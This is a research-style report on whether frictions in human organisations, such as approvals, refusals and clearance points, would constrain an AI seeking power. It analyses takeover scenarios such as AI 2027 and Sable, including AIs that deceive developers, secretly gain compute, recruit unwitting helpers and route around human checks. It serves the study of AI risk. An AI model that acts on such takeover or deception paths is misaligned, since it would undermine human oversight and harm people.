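# How implementation gaps in human organizations constrain an AI seeking real-world power

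## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system that set out to gain power over people would have to do much of its work through them. Officials sign permits, bank staff release payments, contractors lay cables and judges issue orders. These people and their organizations often fail to carry out instructions, even ones that nobody opposes. Researchers who study AI takeover risk disagree about how much protection these failures provide.

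Some think implementation gaps would constrain such an AI a good deal, and that stories of takeover treat a good plan as if it had already been carried out. Adam Elkus complains in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023) that in such stories "it is only human beings that encounter friction". The AI has no body and depends on others for every physical act, yet nobody misreads its orders, cheats it or feeds it bad information. Elkus compares this with Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone, while informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wished to hear. Despite his dictatorial power, he went to war with badly wrong beliefs about whether Ukrainians would fight. *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* similarly calls discussion of takeover in the effective altruism movement, which has given AI risk much attention,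 "highly superficial" about practical obstacles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that the thing to watch is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence alone does not confer it. Kapoor has since said, in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the world.

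The other side holds that a capable AI would seldom need to get its orders carried out by a reluctant organization. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will willingly give AI control because they benefit from it. It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply obeys. If the systems outperform human traders, the obedient firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and leaves the careful one behind. A capable AI might also bypass slow institutions. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, thinks that required approvals slow very intelligent systems a great deal, but accepts that such constraints are weaker where all the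 work is digital.

The two camps are partly talking about different moments. Elkus, who does not claim to have refuted the takeover scenarios, describes an AI that has to win over people with aims of their own. The MIRI essay describes an AI to which those people have already given control. Friction matters a great deal if the AI still needs their agreement, but rather little once it has control. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many steps would still require the cooperation of someone able to refuse when a system began to act against human wishes.

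### Terms

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain enough power, against human wishes, that people can no longer correct or remove them. A club has a small version of this problem when its treasurer is the only signatory on the account, holds the only keys and has changed the rules so that members cannot elect anyone else. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems actively seize power. The definition given here also covers power that people gave away freely, once they want it back and cannot get it.

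Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two stages. In the first, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the second, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Implementation gaps probably matter most between the two stages, because breaking things requires the cooperation of fewer people than running them does.

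A *threat model* sets out step by step how a harm could come about, so that each step can be questioned. In a burglary, for example, the thief must learn that the house is empty, get through a door, carry the goods away and sell them. Luuk does the same for a "fast takeoff", in which catastrophe follows a leap in machine intelligence within minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, must have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, and must quickly turn that knowledge into control. The knowledge and control must together be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the system must misuse them. Most of the steps that involve people occur when the system turns knowledge into control.

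An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and messages. For example, while a chatbot can suggest a hotel, an AI agent can also compare prices, write to the hotel about a late arrival and pay the deposit. Economists use "agent" for somebody who does work on another's behalf, so to avoid confusion this report uses *implementers* for the people and bodies that must act for an instruction to take effect.

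The *implementation gap* is the difference between what a decision-maker orders and what an organization does. A supermarket's head office may tell cashiers to check the age of everyone who buys alcohol, but on a busy Friday they check only the customers who look young. *Friction* is the broader term for the delay, refusal, distortion and cost of acting through people and institutions. Part of it comes from *discretion*, the freedom an implementer has, by rule or in practice, to decide how or whether to act. A traffic officer uses discretion when he lets a driver off with a warning. Junior staff can have a surprising amount of it. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) cites studies of hospital attendants, factory maintenance workers and even prison inmates who gained real power over their organizations because they controlled information, equipment or access to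 people. *Control loss* is the share of an instruction's intent that is lost as it passes down the levels of a tall hierarchy.

*Decoupling* is harder for managers to detect. It occurs when an organization's daily practice doesn't follow its formal policy, or when the practice doesn't produce the intended result. An office may sign its fire-drill log every quarter without holding any drills, or it may hold every drill and still empty the building no faster. The log looks perfect in both cases, so a human or AI manager who relies on it won't see the problem.

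### The AI as principal

Anyone who delegates work faces the *principal-agent problem*, in which the principal, who hands over the work, cannot fully see or control the agent, who does it. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, says the problem arises when the two parties want different things and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to check what the agent is doing. In one of Eisenhardt's examples, a research scientist works on a private project in company time, and management cannot tell because the research is so complex. In another, a scientist claims experience in a specialty that the employer cannot judge. A longer contract does not solve the problem because, as TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* points out, nobody can specify or enforce every relevant act in advance. The principal can pay for monitoring or pay by results, but paying by results makes the agent bear the risk of failures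 that are nobody's fault.

AI safety research usually treats people as the principal and the AI as their agent. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* describes the alignment problem as people needing a system that tries to do what they want. When an AI seeks power, it is the principal, and the clerk, the electrician and the bank's compliance officer are the agents whose conduct it must align with its own aims. Elkus remarked in 2023 that scholars had put great effort into studying machines that frustrate human intentions but had hardly studied people who frustrate a machine's intentions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) does at least list an AI agent delegating to a human as one of the basic forms of delegation.

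A mild version of this has existed for years in ride-hailing, where software allots trips, sets performance measures and enforces rules of behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues count this as management of workers by firms and their AI systems. Elkus draws the opposite lesson from the same industry, where Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to game the software and raise fares. Both can be right, because software can manage a great many routine trips and still lose control wherever drivers understand how it measures them and gain by acting together.

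Since February 2026 a marketplace called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people directly, though people still seem to post most of the jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that of 779 listings, 676 had posters labelled "human" and 72 had posters labelled as an agent or bot, but nobody can verify the labels. One listing paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and asked for a video. The video is the cheapest form of the monitoring Eisenhardt describes. It can check an errand done on camera, but not whether an official argued for a permit or set it aside. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol through which an AI agent could recruit and pay people for arbitrary work across institutions and check that work.

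It is hard to tell how far an AI's goals conflict with those of the people who carry out its instructions. Few people would knowingly help an AI to disempower humanity, but a contractor who is happy to install servers need not know what they are for. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organization theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people carry out without much scrutiny once they accept an authority. An AI with a hidden aim would face only the ordinary slackness of any workplace if its instructions stayed within that zone, but people would question instructions that fell outside it.

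Some people might also share the AI's aim, or think they do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses humans who use AI to seize a country, argues that a takeover is surely easier when the AI assists willing people who already hold power. Eisenhardt's theory predicts this, since an agent who wants what the principal wants doesn't need monitoring. An AI could instead delegate to other AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that such systems also have mismatched goals and unequal information, so an AI that replaces people with software may still face an agency problem.

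### What implementation research adds

Political scientists have studied the gap between orders and results since the early 1970s, calling the field implementation research. Van Meter and Van Horn blamed earlier neglect partly on a naive assumption that a government which makes a policy will also carry it out. Most of the early American studies followed a single programme, such as a federal development project in Oakland, California. Disappointment with the social programmes of the 1960s had prompted much of this work, and its conclusions were gloomy. A second generation compared cases to find out why some programmes did better than others, but still worked "top-down", starting with a decision and asking how far officials had fulfilled it. From the late 1970s, "bottom-up" researchers started instead with the people who deal with a problem locally, and showed that they often turn central programmes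 to their own ends. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (1986), Sabatier, a leading top-down researcher, reviewed more than twenty applications of a checklist he had devised with Daniel Mazmanian. Support from the agency in charge mattered most consistently, and programmes looked much less hopeless when researchers followed them for ten years instead of four.

An analyst who took the cases of the early 1970s as typical would therefore overestimate friction. The amount of friction also depends on the principal. Sabatier observes that policymakers can often choose who will carry out a policy and reduce the number of *clearance points*, where an implementer must agree before a plan can proceed. In six of the twenty-odd cases, policymakers had created new institutions for this purpose. An AI planner could also choose its implementers, but if it had to stay hidden,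 it would have fewer options than a legislature.

### Stopping, delaying and exposing

Friction can stop a plan, delay it or expose it, and arguments about takeover often slide from one of these effects to another.

A refusal can stop a plan only if the planner cannot replace whoever refuses. California's coastal commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect scenic views, but to give the public access to beaches they needed at least half a dozen other agencies to cooperate. They had less success with beach access, and Sabatier attributes this largely to the number of clearance points. The commissions could not replace those agencies with more helpful ones. By contrast, a buyer who can rent the same computers from any of fifty suppliers can still get them if forty-nine refuse.

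Delay is easy to mistake for failure. French technical institutes and American compensatory education, which gave extra help to disadvantaged pupils, both looked like failures in early studies. Sabatier reports that researchers judged them more favorably after a decade in which their supporters learned and adjusted. A plan that takes ten years instead of two still works, unless it depended on speed or someone used the extra time to stop it.

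Luuk has tried to measure the effect of delay on very intelligent systems. In his simulation, agents look for improvements by testing one idea at a time. A more intelligent agent picks better ideas, but each test takes equally long for every agent. In a digital setting without chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added ten steps that required authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The more intelligent agent wastes less time on bad ideas, so waiting for authorization takes up a larger share of its time and reduces its lead. The chokepoints mattered less where physical tests already made everything slow. There, the superintelligent agent's lead over a nearly random searcher fell from 82 times to 43, compared with a fall from 77 to 18 in the digital setting. Luuk's chokepoints only cause delay, and they never turn an agent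 away for good or raise an alarm.

*Exposure* is a failed or refused step that reveals the plan to someone able to stop it. Suppose an embezzler asks a colleague to countersign a false invoice. The embezzler loses only that invoice if the colleague declines and forgets about it, but the whole scheme is over if the colleague calls the auditor. Asking more people makes it more likely that somebody will sign, but also that somebody will report the request. Most everyday friction exposes nothing, because late deliveries and lost forms are too common to arouse suspicion.

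Exposing a dangerous AI would also not necessarily stop it. The MIRI essay describes such an AI as acting either unnoticed or with enough skill and power to overcome resistance, and discovery threatens the plan only if the AI needs to go unnoticed. Friction also hinders the defenders. The essay considers it unlikely that people who noticed the danger would agree in time on what to do, given how little their institutions are trusted.

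### The order of the judgement

The analyst begins with written takeover scenarios, marks every step that needs a person to act, and calculates how likely the whole chain is to succeed if each marked step can fail. The probabilities for each step have to come from evidence, including research on how staff and contractors treat instructions, records of orders that were and weren't carried out, and what AI agents have so far managed to do through people. Steps that only a legal person can take, such as owning a company or suing in court, need a separate check. The analyst then looks for *bypass routes*, ways to reach the goal that avoid the human steps on which friction depends, and counts the delays that would slow the people trying to respond. The analyst adjusts the risk estimate last, because an earlier adjustment would include obstacles that a plan could avoid and extra time that the defenders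 might waste.

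## Finding the steps in takeover scenarios that need people

Takeover scenarios skip administrative steps that people would have to carry out. In AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, America and China speed up their arms race by creating special economic zones in which an AI plans production "and red tape is waived". For that to happen, a legislature or a president must create the zones, regulators must keep out of them, landowners must sell, and power companies must connect the new factories. The scenario therefore leaves out at least four steps at which people could refuse or delay.

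The analyst rewrites the scenario with one event on each line and notes who must act, whether those people know what their work is for, and whether a machine could do the job instead. People who know may refuse or warn somebody. If a machine could do the job, the need for people slows the AI only until somebody builds that machine.

Some events happen only if people do nothing. For example, managers must ignore a warning, or a government must leave the power on. Friction helps the AI here because slow organizations tend not to act, so the analyst should mark these events separately and not count them as obstacles.

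### Four scenarios and the people in them

The "AI headquarters" scenario, debated since 2022, doesn't require superintelligence. It assumes that AIs about as capable as skilled people arrive around 2036. The computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce equal to 5 or 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Companies run the copies for profit. People could still switch off the buildings that house the AIs, so the AIs look for their own property, where they can safely run computers and later factories. Human allies own this property on paper. Some know whom they are helping and expect a reward, while others have been threatened or don't know what they are part of. The scenario is vague about who would build the factories and supply them with parts.

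Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (summarized in SuperSummary's study guide of the same name). A company sells Sable to large corporations, and Sable secretly acquires computers outside their control. It earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people and has a human intermediary keep robots in a remote barn. Hardly any of its helpers know what they are serving. Sable still depends on people to run the power stations and factories, so it looks for a way to weaken human control without wrecking the infrastructure. It chooses a pandemic, after which android factories replace the dead workers. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website that they meant this expansion to be especially slow and comprehensible.

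In AI 2027, researchers find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against its developers, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. Such exposure should end a plan, but a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. Generals overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Investors put trillions of dollars into the special economic zones, where people who have lost their jobs build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Agent-5 could perhaps have staged a coup a year earlier, but people might still have been able to shut it down, so it preferred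 to work through existing institutions. Even in this very fast scenario, new medicines move through the American drug regulator at what AI 2027 calls an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

*Takeover Not Required*, the MIRI essay, describes people willingly handing control to AI rather than a plot of this kind. It starts from cases such as Google's use of an AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, which gave everyone involved the lower electricity bill they wanted. The author expects such handovers to continue until AI runs much of the economy, which resembles what other writers call gradual disempowerment. An AI in that position could use the resources it controls to set up its own power supply and supply chains. The author deliberately leaves out how an AI would build an independent base, so an analyst can't mark which steps need people.

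| Scenario | Step | Who must act | Do they know what they are serving? | Could a machine do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI headquarters | Companies run vast numbers of AIs | Managers and customers | No | No |
| AI headquarters | Allies acquire a safe site | Buyers and tenants | Some do | Partly, by renting servers online |
| AI headquarters | Factories make robots and weapons | Builders and suppliers | Mostly no | Yes, once there are enough robots |
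| Sable, in SuperSummary | Corporations run Sable on their networks | The developer and its customers | No | No |
| Sable, in SuperSummary | Helpers run errands and look after property | People whom Sable pays or befriends | Mostly no | Later |
| Sable, in SuperSummary | Power stations and factories keep running | Much of the workforce | No | Later, with androids |
| AI 2027 | A committee keeps Agent-4 in use | Ten managers and officials | They have a warning but doubt it | No |
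| AI 2027 | Armed forces take humans out of the loop | Senior officers | No | No |
| AI 2027 | Factories fill the new zones | Officials, investors and workers | No | Only the workers' part, later |
| MIRI | Firms connect AI to their systems | Managers and engineers | No | No |
| MIRI | Nobody disconnects it | Everyone who could | They disagree | The step needs only inaction |
| MIRI | The AI sets up its own supplies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

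The steps that only people can perform come early and mostly involve giving permission. Machines can take over the later steps, which are mostly physical work. Nearly everyone in the table acts for ordinary reasons, such as profit, a salary or fear of a rival country. Only the AI headquarters scenario makes much use of allies who knowingly help the AI, so conscience could stop a takeover at few points. There are more chances for ordinary care to stop one, because a customer, an engineer or a committee member might look closely before saying yes.

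A detailed scenario always looks less likely than a vague one because it has more steps that could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Resources for Part II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a few plot choices make any particular path very unlikely. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it, so they often give Sable several ways of doing the same thing. They add in the book's *Why did you pick this setup?* that optimistic stories tend to make the AI "unrealistically powerless". They are right that a step isn't an obstacle if the AI can go around it, but alternatives help much less when they share a step. For example, having five ways to earn money doesn't help the AI if they all need a bank account and no bank will open one for it.

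### Getting people to agree

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama objects that everybody already knows what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners don't want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and will use violence against anyone who interferes. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

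Fukuyama is disputing forecasts of 10 or 20 percent annual economic growth and doesn't discuss takeover, but his water system example shows what a really hard set of human steps looks like. Everyone involved knows what the project is, everyone would lose something by it, and no machine can stand in for the finance minister. Few people in the takeover scenarios are in that position. In AI 2027, the workers in the zones earn "eye-popping salaries", the unemployed receive generous benefits and early investors become trillionaires. An AI that can make people rich can buy off much of the opposition that Fukuyama describes. AI 2027 says much less about the people who would lose, such as those living where the robot economy wants to expand. By 2030 it gets permission to expand there with "little trouble", because so much money is at stake and the AI has captured government and the media. An analyst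 should break that sentence into many separate steps.

Critics of the AI headquarters scenario doubt that an AI could recruit and keep so many human allies. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won people over through their presence and record of success, which an AI would find hard to match by text or video. A human front man could do this for the AI, but the AI would then depend on him. Governments could also freeze its money and blockade any territory it held. Defenders of the scenario reply that many people in history have ruled through someone else, though they admit that some lost power when the official ruler stopped listening.

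Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that tests of AI persuasion have asked very little of people, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. AI 2027 says its scenario would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. The table mostly supports this, since the committee members want to beat China, the generals want better weapons and the workers want the pay. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about persuasion, that would rule out few steps in this scenario, though it would rule out some in scenarios where the AI needs people to help it knowingly.

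Because Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, they would rather keep a very capable AI from gaining it, and they see existing financial controls and safety regulations as layers of protection. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep such an AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws to save time, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

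Agent-4 would pass that sort of trial. It does most of its work extremely well, so its managers give it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for during testing and after release. The two sides therefore disagree at this step about whether tests would catch a dishonest system. If the tests miss the deception, an organization's slowness or stubbornness offers little protection.

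Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more directly with the AI Futures Project about the speed of adoption, which they expect to take decades. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years from the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to reorganize their buildings and the work done in them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) responds that the boldest users set the pace and the careful ones hardly matter. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one member of the team, a doctor, says that this use has mostly bypassed the institutions where doctors work.

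AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, depends on fast adoption in only three places: the AI companies, the government and the military. The team admits that factories and robots face more barriers, though it expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so they say little about some of the scenario's most important steps. Slow adoption in hospitals may be good evidence about factories, but it is weak evidence about what a general would do if he or she believed an enemy was about to get ahead.

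### Factories, power and spare parts

Even when everyone agrees, building things takes time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Critics use these examples against scenarios in which an AI hires a few strangers online and soon has an advanced weapon or a microscopic factory. New technology needs precise machinery, particular materials and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Fukuyama makes a similar point about product design, where people try something, watch it fail and change it. He doubts any amount of intelligence could simulate the physical world well enough to replace this trial and error.

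Defenders of takeover scenarios reply that someone who knows exactly what to do can work far faster than a beginner. Skilled players can finish a video game in a fraction of the usual time without cheating, and a superintelligence might likewise need far fewer experiments than human engineers. But nobody knows the minimum number of experiments a new technology needs, so an analyst should give this reply a wide range of probabilities.

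AI 2027 instead draws a comparison with the Second World War, when governments turned car factories over to planes and tanks, and describes a faster conversion directed by superintelligences. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year. That seems a reasonable argument for speed, but it depends on cooperation. Wartime governments wanted the conversion and had the authority to order it, as do the two governments in the scenario, while a hidden AI with a rented warehouse would not have that support.

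A related argument about logistics has circulated on internet forums. Its proponents say that much of the estimated risk of AI catastrophe assumes a superintelligence could easily solve supply problems, for instance by inventing machines that build whatever they need from local materials. Without such machines, they argue, an AI that attacked people would soon lose the power stations, spare parts and trade it depends on. They expect that electricity grids would collapse within days without people to maintain them. The AI would therefore have to accumulate chips and robots before attacking, which would give people time to notice, restrain it or make a deal with it.

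Opponents of the logistics argument imagine that everyone has died except one very clever AI, which runs on a single chip and has a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the world would be full of abandoned chips. The AI could collect them, repair its robots and take as long as it liked to learn how to make new chips. This works only if such a capable AI can run on so little hardware, and proponents of the logistics argument expect the first dangerous systems to need far more. They also concede that an AI could wait for people to automate the economy. So the argument, if it is right, is a reason to think a sudden takeover is less likely, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover by an AI that waits.

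In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long the wait would be. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years.

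Much of the difference comes from their views on robots. Cotra believes today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee believes their bodies, especially their hands, are also far behind, and that they break down too often. Six years before the interview, he wrote about small delivery robots that already worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots still haven't. He also doubts that textbooks contain what a chip factory's staff know about each machine's settings. Cotra replies that AI could learn this through training or by trial and error, and that companies have strong financial reasons to teach it.

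Cotra and Lee also consider an AI that directs people through cameras and earpieces, much as Agent-5 directs its builders. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough alongside millions of robots, whereas Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be at that mine, and the world has many such places. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with being directed this way.

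Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity. It wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to take over, since dictators also depend on electricians, who can rarely remove them. For each supply step, an analyst should therefore ask whether the people who perform it could use their position to stop the AI. To do that, they would have to know what was happening and act together.

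### A data centre in twelve steps

The scenarios are too complicated for a first calculation, so a smaller, harmless example is useful. Suppose a company asks an AI to get a data centre built. The company will own the building and sign the contracts, so the example doesn't depend on whether an AI could do either itself. The AI can plan, write letters and make phone calls, but it can't do the construction work. Twelve people or organizations must each agree before the data centre can open.

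| | What the AI needs | Who must agree | What it can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A site | A landowner | Ask another landowner |
| 2 | Planning permission | The local council | Appeal, or find another site |
| 3 | An environmental permit | The environmental regulator | Change the design and reapply |
| 4 | A grid connection | The grid operator | Wait, or find another site |
| 5 | Cooling water | The water company | Change the cooling system |
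| 6 | A loan | A bank | Ask another bank |
| 7 | Insurance | An insurer | Ask another insurer |
| 8 | Construction work | A building contractor | Ask another contractor |
| 9 | Computer chips | A supplier | Ask another supplier |
| 10 | A fibre-optic cable | A network company | Ask another company |
| 11 | Safety approval | A building inspector | Fix the fault and ask again |
| 12 | Staff | Technicians and a site manager | Advertise again |

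Everyone in this example knows that they are helping to build a data centre, and the AI is hiding nothing from them. Software could fill in the application forms and compare the insurers' prices, but it couldn't vote in place of the council. The table treats each body as one person who says yes or no, which makes the AI's task look easier than it would be. A real council has planning officers, elected members and a public meeting where neighbours can object to the noise.

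The last column matters as much as the number of steps. If a bank refuses, the AI may lose a week and have to make a few phone calls, but if the grid operator refuses, the AI may have to find a new site, which requires a new landowner, planning permission and environmental permit.

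## Calculating whether a chain of approvals holds

If each of the twelve people and bodies in the data centre example is 90 percent likely to agree, the chance that all twelve agree is 28 percent. Political scientists have argued about this kind of calculation since 1973, when Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a study of a federal jobs project in Oakland, California.

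### The Oakland project

In 1965 Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), which mainly paid for public works in places with high unemployment. The next year it had $23 million available for Oakland and announced that its projects there would create 3,000 jobs. It wanted those jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. A large part of the plan was an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build it with federal money and lease it to World Airways, which would hire and help train the unemployed.

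Hardly anybody opposed this, but small things went wrong for years. World Airways rejected any contract that would let the EDA take money back if hiring fell short, and agreed only to write a hiring plan. The training scheme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, a state department and units of two other federal departments. After nearly two years of talks, one of the federal departments vetoed it. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to cover the difference. The EDA tried to use this request to get firmer promises on hiring, and construction stood still until it refused the money in early 1969. At about the same time, World Airways replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs to minorities. Nobody signed the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971.

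By then the EDA had spent about $10 million, and the project had created no more than 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed. Other counts are much higher. Miernyk (1977) reports in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland by the end of 1972, which probably includes work outside the original plan. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote in December 1973 that a new port terminal and an industrial park had created over 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minorities. Miernyk could not settle the dispute, because the official employment figures combined Oakland with San Francisco and several whole counties.

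The mayor's figure came from the Port, which had received much of the money, and it doesn't show how many of those workers would have found jobs anyway. But if the EDA deserves credit for even a fifth of them, the project created 1,000 jobs. That would make it slow and disappointing, but far from the near-total failure it is famous for being.

O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, recounts that the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, yet several years later almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky's book attributed this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", chiefly the number of people who had to agree and then stick to what they had agreed. O'Toole also points out that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards. Analysts should therefore be cautious, since an explanation made to fit one failure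 may not predict the next.

### Multiplying the approvals

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in Oakland, each needing a decision before the project could move. Most decisions required more than one participant to agree, so there were 70 clearance points, one for each participant's agreement. If each clearance has the same chance *p* of going through, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* go through is *pⁿ*.

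| Chance of each clearance | All 12 go through | All 70 go through | Clearances that bring the chance below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 54% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 28% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | 7% | 0.00002% | 4 |

Someone who agrees to 90 percent of reasonable requests is unusually helpful, but if a project needs approval from 70 such people, only about one project in 1,600 will get through. If the approvals come one after another and each takes three weeks, the process takes four years even when everybody says yes.

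An analyst can run the same calculation backwards to test an estimate. Suppose somebody believes that a takeover scenario with twelve human steps has an even chance of working. If any refusal would end the plan, the estimate implies that each step has on average a 94 percent chance of succeeding. That figure may be justified, but people who estimate the whole scenario at once seldom notice that they have assumed it.

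The formula predicts far too much failure. Federal programmes often need dozens of agreements, and many of them work. Miernyk summarizes an evaluation by the Boise Cascade Center for Community Development of 139 of the EDA's public works projects, of which 68 percent had some effect on jobs. The measure was generous, since it included jobs saved and jobs expected later. Most of the EDA's public works money also went to simpler things than a hangar with a hiring plan, such as water and sewer systems. Still, if each project had needed 70 clearances, the average clearance would have needed a 99.5 percent chance of approval to produce that result. Either people agree far more often than 90 or 95 percent suggests, or a refusal seldom stops a project.

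### Persistence, packages and bandwagons

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, argued that a refusal is often not final. She kept the probability theory but dropped the assumption that planners ask each person once and accept the answer. Her corrections made success look much more likely and matched things officials already do.

The simplest way to improve the odds is to ask again. If each request has a 90 percent chance of approval and the planner can make it twice, with the second answer independent of the first, the chance of passing each clearance rises to 99 percent, and the chance of passing all 70 rises from 0.06 to 49 percent. A third try at each clearance would raise it to 93 percent. Even if each request had only a 50 percent chance, ten tries at each clearance would also give 93 percent.

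Planners can also package clearances by asking people to agree to several things at once. If they could settle 70 matters in ten packages, each with a 90 percent chance of approval, they would succeed 35 percent of the time. A package may have a lower chance than that, because it gives people more to object to. The EDA tried something similar when it tied the Port's request for money to the airline's promises on hiring, and the disagreement about hiring delayed construction.

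A bandwagon forms when each agreement makes the next one more likely. Suppose the first person has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and each yes halves the chance that the next person refuses. All 70 people then agree 81 percent of the time, even though the first person is as likely to refuse as before. Raising money for a company or charity often works this way, because investors and donors like to know who else has joined.

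Bowen's last tactic, policy reduction, means asking for less. World Airways became easier to satisfy once it promised less in its hiring plan, but those promises were the reason for the project. How much an AI could give up would depend on its goal. An AI trying to run on more computers could replace one site with another, but an AI trying to take over could not drop whatever step stops people from switching it off.

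An AI seems well suited to persistence. It doesn't get bored or embarrassed, it can write a new application in seconds, and it can approach fifty suppliers at once. This makes asking again easier, but it doesn't change how many grid operators serve a town or how long a council waits before hearing an appeal.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the original model and found that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that its apparent proof rests on its assumptions and computations. In the table above, raising the probability of each of the 70 clearances from 95 to 99 percent makes success eighteen times as likely. No expert could tell a 95 percent chance of approval from a 99 percent chance by reading about an office, so a forecast that depends on the difference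 is of little use.

Alexander also objected that the model fits only one special case, a plan in which everyone has a veto, answers once and ignores what the others do. Real organizations often depend on each other. For instance, a bank that has lent money for a data centre has a strong interest in getting it connected to the grid, and may phone the grid operator itself. Alexander thought a plan might even need such interdependence to succeed, in which case adding a participant can improve its chances.

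The belief that every extra link makes failure likelier has survived these criticisms. In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) found it still common among policymakers, although hardly anyone had investigated it further since Bowen wrote. Meanwhile, researchers in several fields had begun to examine what happens between a government's intentions and its results. In *And the rest is implementation*, Hupe and Hill (2016) argue that people who see implementation as a technical leftover of policymaking pay too little attention to ambiguity and conflict, and so can only partly explain disappointing results. Hupe and Hill expect to learn more from studies of the street level, where officials deal with the public.

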